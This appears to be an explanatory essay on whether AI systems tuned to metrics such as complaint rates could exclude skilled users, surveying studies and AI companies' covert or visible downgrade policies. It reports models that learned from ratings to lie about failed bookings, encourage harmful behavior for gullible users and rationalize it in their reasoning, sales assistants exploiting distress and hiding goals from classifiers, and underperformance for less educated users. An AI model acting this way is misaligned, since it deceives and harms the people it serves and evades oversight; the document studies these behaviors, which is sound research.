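In the retention models, users leave because the model serves them badly, and the model gains nothing when they leave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that do gain. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. Their example is a news recommender whose owners judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can score better by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

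They call an incentive "present" if some behavior would improve the score, "revealed" if the learner would tend to learn that behavior given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden". In the chatbot example, the incentive to lose skilled users is present as soon as the company adopts the complaint rate as its target. Whether it is revealed depends on the training method.

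To find out which methods reveal such incentives, Krueger and colleagues built two very small tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. If it makes a deliberately bad guess about one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

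| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating loses half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. Giving an expert a useless answer is similar, because it lowers today's score and raises later ones. The researchers wanted a learner that ignored the future, so defecting was the right behavior.

Simple short-sighted learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%, a method called population-based training. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often failed. Each copy was still short-sighted, but those that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the copies were compared, so more of them were kept.

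A company that compares versions of a chatbot on live users selects in a similar way, though the result would be a tuned system rather than a learned policy. Suppose it gives a new version to 10,000 people. The new version makes as many errors as the old one, but its manner irritates experts, and half of them leave in the first week. The complaint rate among those who stay is 1.08%, against 1.16% for the old version. After a month, with each user asking one question a day, a standard test that treats each answer as independent would find the difference statistically significant, and the team would probably release the new version.

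Krueger and colleagues also found a case with no selection between copies. They used Q-learning, in which a learner keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings. The learner gave future rewards no weight and acted at random one time in ten, but in three of five runs it still cooperated 80–90% of the time.

A learner that mostly repeats its previous action mostly receives a reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting. It therefore wrongly attributes the higher reward to cooperating, although defecting would earn a higher reward in any given round.

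Repeated retraining could produce the same confusion in a chatbot. One version might be curt for months and lose its expert users, while another is thorough and keeps them. Suppose users complain about 1.00% of the first version's answers and 1.16% of the second's. If the company trains the next model on both sets of logs, curtness will appear to satisfy users, even if curt answers never satisfied anyone. The model would then learn to be curt without anyone choosing that and without any planning of its own. This example extrapolates from an experiment that used a two-move game and did not involve language models.

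The researchers' larger simulation was a news recommender. Users grew more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them, and seeing an article also increased their interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also made the user base change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The researchers had built the simulation so that users would shift under ordinary training too. Only recommenders that were already more than 60% accurate caused extra shift under population-based training, so weaker ones apparently could not raise their accuracy by changing the user base.

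Rotating learners through different copies of the environment was meant to remove the incentive by preventing any learner from benefiting from its earlier actions. This worked well in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

A simple rule can drive most of one group off a platform, even without competition between learners. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) simulates a recommender that shows an item only to people it expects to click on it. In the simulation, everyone else left, and their replacements tended to come from whichever group was larger. The group with less interest in the item fell from 504 of 1,000 users to 89, and the people who stayed in either group were those interested in the item.

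Hardt calls a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it generates gives the same model back, and "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment generates. A chatbot that keeps its experts and has a complaint rate of 1.16% could be stable, but one that drives them away and has a rate of 1.00% scores better. Plain retraining is a search for a stable model and doesn't generally favor the second chatbot. Choosing between deployed versions by their results does favor it, so how a company picks its releases may affect exclusion more than how often it retrains.

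### Leaving and being driven out

The complaint rate falls both when experts leave because the product is poor and when the system or the company improves the metric by making them leave. The first is passive loss, and the second is active exclusion.

Passive loss and active exclusion should look different in other data. Under passive loss, experts and novices get equally good answers to the same question, and fixing errors should retain more experts. If the system is actively excluding individual experts, it gives them worse answers than it gives novices to the same question, which researchers can test directly in language models. An irritating change applied to everybody is harder to classify, because it may begin as an accident and become exclusion when the company keeps it because the metric improved.

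Experts may also leave for reasons unrelated to the product, such as a competitor's release. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study when repeated retraining can keep up with both the changes a model causes in its users and those that would have happened anyway. A company that loses expert users has to separate these two causes before it can blame its chatbot.

Surveying current users won't settle the question. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) examines how well a company can learn about all potential users of an app from its existing ones when both groups react to the app. In the worst case, existing users appear to confirm the model's predictions while the wider population contradicts them. For the chatbot, that could mean that current users are content but many experts tried it only once. Those experts may not know why they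 got a bad answer, or whether other people got a better one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, identifies users' imprecise understanding of the model they face as a neglected topic.

There seems to be little research on active exclusion itself. Pagan and colleagues classified 27 papers on feedback loops in automated decisions, and Baumann (2025) reprints their classification in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. Three of the papers study "sampling" loops, in which decisions affect which people appear next, and none studies an "adversarial" loop.

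However, "adversarial" here refers to strategic behavior by people, such as students who cram for an admissions test, not by the system. Experts might create an adversarial sampling loop by boycotting a chatbot until it improves. So the category being empty doesn't mean that nobody had studied systems that drive people away. Krueger and colleagues had done so in simulation.

Evidence from products in use is even scarcer. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reviewed mathematical models of how recommender systems and their users affect each other. It found that the literature concentrated on anticipating and controlling the effects on society, and that much less work monitored what happens in practice.

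### Whether experts pay too much to lose

One objection is that experts are often the best customers. A law firm may pay far more for a chatbot than a casual user, and no sensible company would drive the firm away just to reduce complaints.

Suppose each ordinary user in the example pays $20 a month and each skilled user pays $200. The skilled users then bring in $40,000 of the company's $236,000 monthly revenue, or 17%. If the company tunes the chatbot to total revenue, losing them lowers the metric by 17%, and the objection holds. But the complaint rate still falls from 1.16% to 1.00% when they leave, and a training process that uses only ratings doesn't account for how much each user pays.

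Weighting each user's complaints by what the user pays would make the problem worse. The weighted complaint rate starts at 2.36%, because the experts' complaints now count ten times as much, and it falls to 1.00% if they leave. To get the same drop by fixing errors, the company would have to eliminate more than half of them. Weighting increases the reward for losing experts as well as the reward for serving them well. The company needs to measure a total instead of a rate, with a departing customer's payments counted as a loss.

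The objection also assumes that skill and payment go together, but an academic who probes a free chatbot or a hobbyist who enjoys getting past its safeguards pays nothing. Both may still be worth keeping for the errors they reveal, just as a bookmaker might accept a winner to improve its odds, but that value won't appear in their accounts. None of the studies above measures what skilled users pay AI companies.

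Even a skilled user who pays may cost more than she brings in. If she pays $20 a month for unlimited use but uses $50 worth of computing, the company loses $30 a month on her, and its total profit rises when she leaves. Its motive for excluding her would then be her heavy use rather than her criticism, but excluding her would still remove a critic of the chatbot.

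## What experiments show about language models treating users differently

A model that drove away its skilled users would have to act differently depending on what it infers about the user, which is called user-conditional behavior. Researchers have produced this behavior in the laboratory and have found weaker forms of it in ordinary models. In the clearest cases, though, models treat skilled users comparatively well and give worse treatment to the people least likely to notice it.

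### Training a model on simulated thumbs up and thumbs down

The most direct evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the experiment with a chatbot that learned to pick out gullible users. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues wanted to know what a model would learn from its users' ratings if some users gave high ratings to harmful replies. They built four settings:

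| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking help | Asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, or discourage the booking |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion through the question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

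Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the chatbot talked to many of these simulated users, and the researchers marked conversations with especially high ratings as thumbs up and those with especially low ratings as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot toward the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with the updated version. The original model, a small Llama, had already had safety training and behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations, but it learned harmful behavior within a few rounds.

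In the booking setting, the user could not see the tool fail, and admitting the failure tended to earn the model a low rating. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This last tactic is the closest the experiment came to exclusion, because it steered users away from a request that would have earned the model a low rating, though it did not steer them away from the chatbot itself.

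At first, every simulated user could reward harmful replies. Since this is unrealistic for therapy, the researchers then divided them into two groups. "Gameable" users would reward harmful encouragement, and their background information suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others were independent-minded and preferred sound advice. The model still learned to single out the gameable users when they were only 2% of users, and the effect showed little sign of fading at smaller shares. It also persisted when the background information didn't mention gullibility, so the model could evidently use other cues.

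Standard tests missed most of this behavior. The researchers ran public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language, and the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When 2% of users were gameable, the differences disappeared. Benchmark questions seldom describe a dependent therapy patient, so they probably did not trigger the behavior the models had learned.

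Two attempted remedies partly failed. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm but improved benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers also had a second model veto problematic conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting, instead of lying about successful bookings, the chatbot tried more often to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot learned harmful behavior even from the borderline conversations that the veto let through.

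The model's written reasoning did not reliably reveal this behavior either. When the researchers let a trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiment had no real users. The researchers thought that repeatedly deploying such models to the public would be expensive and possibly unethical, and they conceded that the feedback in the advice setting was unrealistic. They pointed to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Paid evaluators are harder to target individually than chatbot users, because a model usually has no information about its evaluators, while users reveal a good deal about themselves.

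### Why critics would see nothing wrong

This is the reverse of exclusion, because a skilled user who would have objected to the harmful advice gets good advice and has nothing to report. If a hundred such critics tested the chatbot by talking to it as themselves, all of them would get sensible advice. Their reports would be misleading about the product even though each one accurately described that person's conversations.

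A random sample of users would be more informative, though it would have to be large. If 2% of users are gameable, a sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of including none of them. Even if the model gave harmful advice in every conversation with a gameable user, the average rate of harmful advice across all users would be only 2%.

Treating critics well can also improve a company's metric slightly more than losing them would. In the earlier example, losing the chatbot's 200 skilled users cut its complaint rate from 1.16% to 1.00%. If the chatbot instead kept them and gave them no wrong answers, the rate would fall to 0.98%, because ordinary users' 98 complaints would be spread over 10,000 daily answers instead of 9,800. Ordinary users would still get 980 wrong answers a day.

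Whether a model could do this depends on why its answers are wrong. The therapy chatbot could give anyone good advice, but gave harmful advice where that earned a higher rating. A chatbot that doesn't know a tax rule can't give a tax lawyer the right answer, even if it recognizes that she is one. So selective good behavior seems most likely when wrong answers please users more or take less computation to produce. Excluding skilled users seems most likely when the model can't give them better answers.

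Critics can still see some of the damage that feedback causes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users spread false information through a model's answers, and a skilled user might come across the errors as easily as anyone else.

### Models that a business tells to sell something

More recent work studies models that receive a hidden instruction instead of learning from ratings. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as companies' chat assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. In one, a passenger who is very short of money must choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without an instruction, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline told it to promote the voucher, the model cited the passenger's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

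To check whether models were targeting a weakness, the researchers paired each message with a control that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They measured how much more often a model used the customer's statement to apply pressure when it had a goal than when it didn't. In the nine open models, the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for their controls, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers. Twelve of the full set of 15 models exploited distress or money worries in this way.

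Knowledge had a different effect. The increase was 3.4 points larger for customers who said they understood the subject than for those who admitted they didn't. Claiming some expertise therefore gave no protection, and the models used that claim as a selling point slightly more often than they exploited an admission of ignorance.

Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's goal in at most 2.1% of replies, but the newest Gemini model in the study exploited users' distress and money worries more than most of the open models.

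The model is carrying out a company rule given in a hidden instruction, but the study also tested whether an outsider could identify the cause. Classifiers that read the customer's message and the reply distinguished exploitative from ordinary sales pressure about 83% of the time. Classifiers that read only the reply usually detected whether a business had set a goal, scoring above 93 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But when the model was instructed to hide its goal, their score on closed models fell to 53. Two people who tried 50 of these cases got 56% and 66% right. Training the classifiers on several styles of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the score to 84, but an ordinary customer with one suspicious answer doesn't have those training examples.

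### Worse answers for users described as less educated

Models can treat users differently even if nobody trained or instructed them to do so. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 on 1,000 school science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

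All three models were less accurate on the questions about misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education or imperfect English. The effect was weaker on the science questions, where GPT-4's decline for less educated users could have been due to chance. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was both less educated and a non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, it wrote that the terminology seemed to be outside the user's experience "in your small village". It answered the same questions correctly for other users. For some highly educated users, it was more accurate than with no biography.

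Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human raters may be part of the cause. If raters who know little about a topic reward answers that confirm what they already believe, a model could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem uninformed. The researchers didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the pattern resembles what happened in the therapy experiment, since the people who get the worst answers are also the least able to notice the errors.

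A later study, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), tested separately how two open models respond to what users say about themselves and to how they write. The requests concerned politics, religion, race and gender. Some began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others signaled the same group only through African American or Singaporean English. Stating a Black identity raised the refusal rate. Writing in dialect cut refusals nearly to zero and brought the answers closer to the reference text, but the answers also contained more negative material, especially about politics and religion. The researchers created the dialect requests artificially by rewriting only the instruction, so the requests may not represent how people naturally write.

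The same group membership thus had opposite effects depending on how the model learned of it. Research on experts usually has the user state a qualification, so its results may not apply when a model can only infer expertise from the way someone writes. A tax lawyer, for example, seldom begins a question by saying that she is one.

These effects may also be weaker in more recent models. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to play people with different demographic identities and counted how often the models refused harmless tasks. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 87% of the time, and one of the Llama 3.2 models refused only 0.1% of the time. But refusals rose between two generations of Google's Gemma. The researchers concluded that earlier work had probably overestimated the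 effect of identity, and that the choice of model and task mattered more. The comparison with Poole-Dayan and colleagues is imperfect because the identities were assigned to the model and not to the user. Still, figures from 2024 models are a poor guide to the products people use now.

### Whether models represent a user's expertise

To treat experts differently, a model must have some internal trace of who the experts are. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for one in three small open models. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers collected these vectors for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and for others such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." Subtracting the novices' average from the experts' gave an expertise direction,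 **e**. They could then score any new prompt, with vector **h**, by how far it pointed that way:

expertise score = **h** · **e** / ‖**e**‖.

The score worked roughly as intended. In nearly every field, users who claimed a profession relevant to the question scored higher than users who claimed an unrelated one. The researchers also changed the vectors directly, which is called steering. Steering toward **e** made the answers harder to read, with longer sentences and less familiar words, and steering in the opposite direction made them simpler.

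The direction affected judgments as well as style. When the smallest model screened résumés for an IT job, it recommended hiring 49.6% of candidates. Steering toward expertise raised this to 74.6%, and steering away lowered it to 24.8%. Steering shows that the model can use the information when researchers amplify it, but not how much the model uses it without steering.

The score also varied with facts that have no bearing on competence, such as the user's income. A model that acted on the score would misjudge who was skilled, as bookmakers do with casual bettors. Some demographic differences in the score did not appear in the reading level of the answers, so testing only the answers would have missed them.

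An earlier study, *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion. The models agreed with the wrong opinion 64% of the time on average, and a user claiming to be a beginner or a professor changed a model's agreement rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points. The models' internal representations of users at different levels of expertise largely overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the models did not encode expertise.

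Both studies examined an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so model size doesn't explain their disagreement, but their methods may. Fuentes and Mueller built their direction from the difference between the averages of two clouds of points, and those averages can differ even when the clouds overlap heavily. Their tasks also gave expertise more chance to matter, since a model can adapt an explanation to a specialist but can adapt little when it answers with a single letter from A to D. The most likely interpretation is that small models hold some information about a user's claimed expertise but don't use it in many tasks.

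Claimed expertise is only a proxy for skill. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) had seven models use a workplace's Slack messages to estimate what 27 people there knew. The best model's estimates differed from the people's own ratings by an average of 21 percentage points. If those ratings had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, guessing 50 every time would have been off by an average of 25. Extra messages helped only slightly. People also misjudge their own knowledge, so the models may have done better than this suggests. A chatbot with a record of how often a user had corrected it would have a more relevant clue than claimed expertise or workplace messages.

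*Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes a system that questions the user, estimates their expertise from the replies, and then answers. The aim is to give each person a suitable explanation, but the same estimate could also be used to treat some users worse.

### Whether claiming expertise changes the answer

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested whether five open models answer differently depending on who the user claims to be, and registered their predictions in advance. They asked each of 50 harmless medical questions four ways: with no introduction, as a patient, as a physician and as a pharmacology researcher. Answers averaged 188 words with no introduction, 259 for patients, and 268 for both physicians and researchers. After allowing for differences between questions and models, stating any identity lengthened the answer by about 45%. Answers to physicians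 and patients did not differ reliably in length. The study didn't measure quality, so it doesn't show whether the extra words were useful.

They had also predicted that experts would get fewer safety warnings, but the results did not support this. On 50 safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, warnings appeared in 90.8% of answers to anonymous users, 94.4% of answers to physicians and 89.6% of answers to researchers. Patients got warnings most often, in 99.2% of answers, perhaps because their introduction mentioned a new prescription.

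Claiming expertise had little effect on factual accuracy either. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put 42,000 questions with known answers to 14 models and added a user's opinion in 21 wordings. Whether the user claimed to be an expert changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. Accuracy differed just as little between prompts that said "I will be evaluating your response" and prompts that expressed complete trust in AI. Small changes of grammar had a much larger effect. When the user presented a wrong answer as something "we" believed, accuracy was 29 points lower than when the user gave no opinion.

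None of this suggests that current models punish people for claiming expertise. But these studies tested models as released, and their training may not have rewarded them for distinguishing experts from other users. The therapy chatbot at first gave gameable and independent users similar advice, and learned to distinguish them only after the ratings rewarded it for doing so. A null result from an off-the-shelf model is therefore weak evidence about a model that a company has retrained for months on complaints from identifiable users.

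### No demonstration of learned exclusion

No published study appears to show a language model learning to drive skilled users away, either in deployment or in the laboratory, although simple learning algorithms have shifted their user base in simulated news recommendation. Small models do carry information about the expertise a user claims, and feedback training can make a model single out a small group of users. But no experiment appears to have combined these in a model that gives skilled users worse answers because their departure improves its score.

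The nearest case with real users is Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions. Han and colleagues found that the model not only repeated sign-offs but also ended conversations unnecessarily. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing them a wonderful day. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, and the trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

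The chatbot said goodbye repeatedly because people tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The repeated goodbyes were most common when the user's message was unclear, and nothing indicates that they were aimed at experts. But a chatbot that ends conversations early will receive fewer corrections, because users often correct it in their next message.

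### An experiment that would test for it

Researchers could build the missing experiment largely from existing parts. Williams and colleagues published their code, and *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model learning from its users' reactions, already includes simulated users who can give up and leave. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Simulated users ask questions with known answers. Most of them notice 10% of errors, and a small minority notice 90%. Only their writing and their earlier corrections show which group they belong to.
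2. After each answer, a user can continue, complain or leave for good. Bad answers make leaving more likely, especially for skilled users.
3. The researchers train copies of one model to lower the complaint rate among users who remain.
4. They train control copies in the same way, except that users leave at random whatever answers they get. Driving people away is then impossible.
5. They ask every copy the same new questions, once with a skilled user's history and once with an ordinary user's.

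The result to look for is a gap in useful answers that exists only when bad answers can make people leave:

(ordinary − skilled) in the main version − (ordinary − skilled) in the control.

A positive number would indicate exclusion, while a negative one would mean the model had learned to satisfy its critics, as the therapy chatbot did. Suppose 90% of answers are useful for each group in each version, except for skilled users in the main version, where 85% are. An experiment with about 1,250 questions per group in each version would detect that difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

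The questions should include some that the model can't answer correctly. Otherwise it could lower its complaint rate by answering skilled users correctly. The model should also be allowed to say that it doesn't know, since many experts would accept that and stay.

Training is the hardest part. In the earlier example, a useless answer raised complaints at first and brought a benefit only after about three weeks. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became so unstable that harmful behavior did not increase much beyond the level seen with one or two steps. A negative result might therefore mean only that the training method was too weak. One alternative is to train many copies and keep those with the lowest complaint rates. In an earlier experiment, this kind of selection led short-sighted learners to act on delayed rewards.

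In another set of copies, each departure could count as a loss. If the gap disappeared in those copies, the metric would be the likely cause, and the experiment would also have tested a remedy.

Outsiders could run a simpler test on a real product that remembers past conversations. They would open pairs of accounts and, for a month, correct the chatbot's errors in one account of each pair, chosen at random, and let them pass in the other. They would then ask the same new questions from both accounts, and graders who didn't know which was which would compare the answers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that recent models often suspect they are being tested, so the questions would have to look like ordinary use.

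If the accounts that made corrections got worse answers, the testers would still not know why. The company might have a rule that moves those accounts to a weaker model, which would produce the same gap even if the model had not learned to treat them differently. The testers could find out only from the company's records of which model answered each question and what instructions it was given.

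## How AI companies restrict or downgrade expert users

Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules that can give a user a weaker model than the one the user chose. They introduced these rules to prevent misuse, mainly in hacking and biology. The rules depend on what people ask for, not on how many errors they catch, but professionals in those fields often ask for the same things as criminals. An engineer checking her own company's software for security holes sends many of the same requests as someone trying to break in.

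When an AI company's software flags a request, the company sometimes substitutes a fallback, which is an answer from a less capable model. Companies also refuse some flagged requests, delay others, and restrict accounts that trigger too many flags.

### From a flagged request to a restricted account

The flag usually comes from a classifier, a smaller AI system that estimates whether a conversation is dangerous. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, it described a monitor with two tiers, a filter designed to miss very little and a classifier that reasons about the user's requests and the model's actions.

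In Anthropic's apps, an older model then answers and the app shows the user which one, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document for its model Claude Fable 5. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal and a reason by default, but they can choose a fallback instead.

OpenAI explains on a help page that users of GPT-5.6, a later model, may first have to wait while an extra automated check runs. The answer then either continues or doesn't appear. Users can sometimes retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable.

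Repeated flags can affect a whole account. OpenAI tracks each account's risk over time, using strikes and expert reviews. After many risky-looking requests about hacking or biology, it may check every request from that account to its stronger GPT-5.6 models, even after the user moves on to an unrelated topic. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary suspensions for developers and mentions a seven-day period. If a business doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier, one user's requests can cause the whole business to lose access.

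Most of these steps resemble something a bookmaker does:

| AI company | Bookmaker |
|---|---|
| Delays a request for an extra check | Holds a bet for staff to inspect |
| Answers one request with a weaker model | Accepts a smaller stake on one bet |
| Refuses a request | Refuses a bet |
| Checks every request from an account | Sets a low stake factor across the site |
| Suspends access | Sets the stake factor to zero |

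The account-wide checks most closely resemble a stake factor because they apply to a person's requests on any subject. A colleague could send the same harmless request from another account and get an answer without the delay.

A fallback is harder to express as a single number because its effect depends on the task. Suppose the stronger model completes 80% of one type of programming task and the weaker model completes 60%. A flagged user then gets three quarters of the normal service, like a bettor with a stake factor of 0.75. For a task that only the stronger model can do, the factor is zero. A bettor can see that a stake has been reduced, but a weaker answer may look normal unless the company labels it.

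OpenAI's account-wide checks are meant to expire, whereas most of the stake factors in the Massachusetts study had not changed after six months. But new activity that looks risky extends the checks. They will soon end for someone who asked a few questions about hacking out of curiosity, but a professional security tester may keep extending them by doing her job.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

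Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a few vetted partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. For the general release, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

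Anthropic treated a fourth subject, the development of frontier (most advanced) language models, differently. Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with this work, but less effectively and without telling the user. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* reproduces the passage from the original system card, which gives designing AI chips and building systems that train a model across many computers as examples of affected work.

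According to the rest of the passage, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, steering the model through changes to its internal vectors, or using a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

The limits would have mattered a great deal to the organizations concerned, even though the first figure is very small. If those organizations used Fable 5 about as much as everyone else, roughly 30% of their traffic would have received weakened answers. The true share was probably lower, because a company that builds AI models is likely to use Fable 5 more than most.

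Anthropic had therefore published the policy, but nobody could tell when it applied to them. Objections began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected several:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in this way.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said it strengthened the argument that companies had used AI safety to justify acting like monopolies.
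- Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, expected medical researchers who use AI to suffer as well.
- Jeremy Howard, who runs the nonprofit Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its own best model for frontier research while weakening it for others.

Howard's objection applies most directly to Anthropic's stated reason for the limits, a worry about speeding up developers who might lack safeguards like its own. Anthropic said it was unsure how serious this risk was. The limits would not slow Anthropic itself. Howard proposed instead that the company with the top model give up using it for frontier research and let everyone else have access (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's position makes sense if its safeguards are better than its rivals', but a company that only wanted to stay ahead could adopt the same policy.

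Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that other critics feared the limits would keep academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Suppose Fable 5 could solve 70% of a set of AI engineering problems without the limits and 50% with them. An academic who ran the test would report 50% and have no way of knowing that Anthropic had lowered the score.

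### Why Anthropic hid the limits, and why it stopped

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release. It apologized, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests about frontier development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking and biology already did. By June 11 it had rewritten the system card to match, but the restriction remained. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

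Willison also quotes Anthropic's explanation to developers that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which Anthropic said let it release Fable 5 quickly, as it had wanted, with very few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake).

A restriction is easier to get around when users can see it. Suppose a classifier misses one in ten wordings of a forbidden request. If a notice appears whenever it catches one, a persistent person will get through after about ten tries on average, and he will know he has succeeded because no notice appears. Without notices, he will have ten answers, nine of them weakened, and must work out which one to trust. The company can keep the notice and have the classifier catch nearly every wording, but the classifier will then also catch more harmless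 requests that sound similar.

This reasoning also explains why Uber's Greyball worked on inspectors. It is sound but incomplete, because people whose harmless requests trigger a hidden limit don't know about it either and can't report the mistake. Complaints would therefore have been a poor check on Anthropic's expectation of very few false positives, and outsiders would have had to trust the company.

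The critics got visibility, but the change probably made things worse for some other users. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that people might experience more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. If that trade-off is real, some AI developers who would have received normal answers under the narrow hidden version would now see a fallback.

### OpenAI's rerouting in Codex

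OpenAI had already moved users to a weaker model without notifying them in the product. It released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, for use in Codex, its AI coding tool. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model scored markedly higher than rival systems on coding tests. It was also the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, meaning it might remove important obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks.

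OpenAI did publish its policy. Its technical document for the model mentioned routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that the safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while the company calibrated its classifiers, and offered them a way to verify their identity.

A customer who hadn't read those documents could easily have missed what was happening. On February 12, a user wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, that Codex had suddenly become much slower and felt different in the afternoon. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. It happened again later, even though the user had verified their identity by then.

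In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another customer pasted what appears to be the company's response. OpenAI planned to add notices throughout Codex to tell users about the rerouting, which implies that the notices weren't there yet.

Some of OpenAI's cyber misuse flags that month were errors caused by a bug. The company appears to have fixed it, and the affected users did not have to do anything to regain access to the model. At the time, though, they could not easily tell whether the cause was a bug, a misjudgment by the classifier, or a deliberate decision about their account.

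*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post that summarizes OpenAI's documentation, reports that Codex displayed a notice by the end of April. Requests meant for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 could fall back to GPT-5.2, so customers who had chosen GPT-5.5 could drop several versions. Repeated flags could send every request from an account to GPT-5.2 until the restriction expired or the user obtained verified access. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead lets the user decide whether to retry with the weaker model, and it says this control will not switch models silently.

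Neither company told users at the moment it gave them a weaker answer, but OpenAI's version was much easier to detect. Its logs recorded which model had responded, so one suspicious customer could confirm in an afternoon that a different model had answered. Under Anthropic's original plan, Fable 5 itself would have answered, so the model name in a log would have looked normal.

### Complaints about false positives

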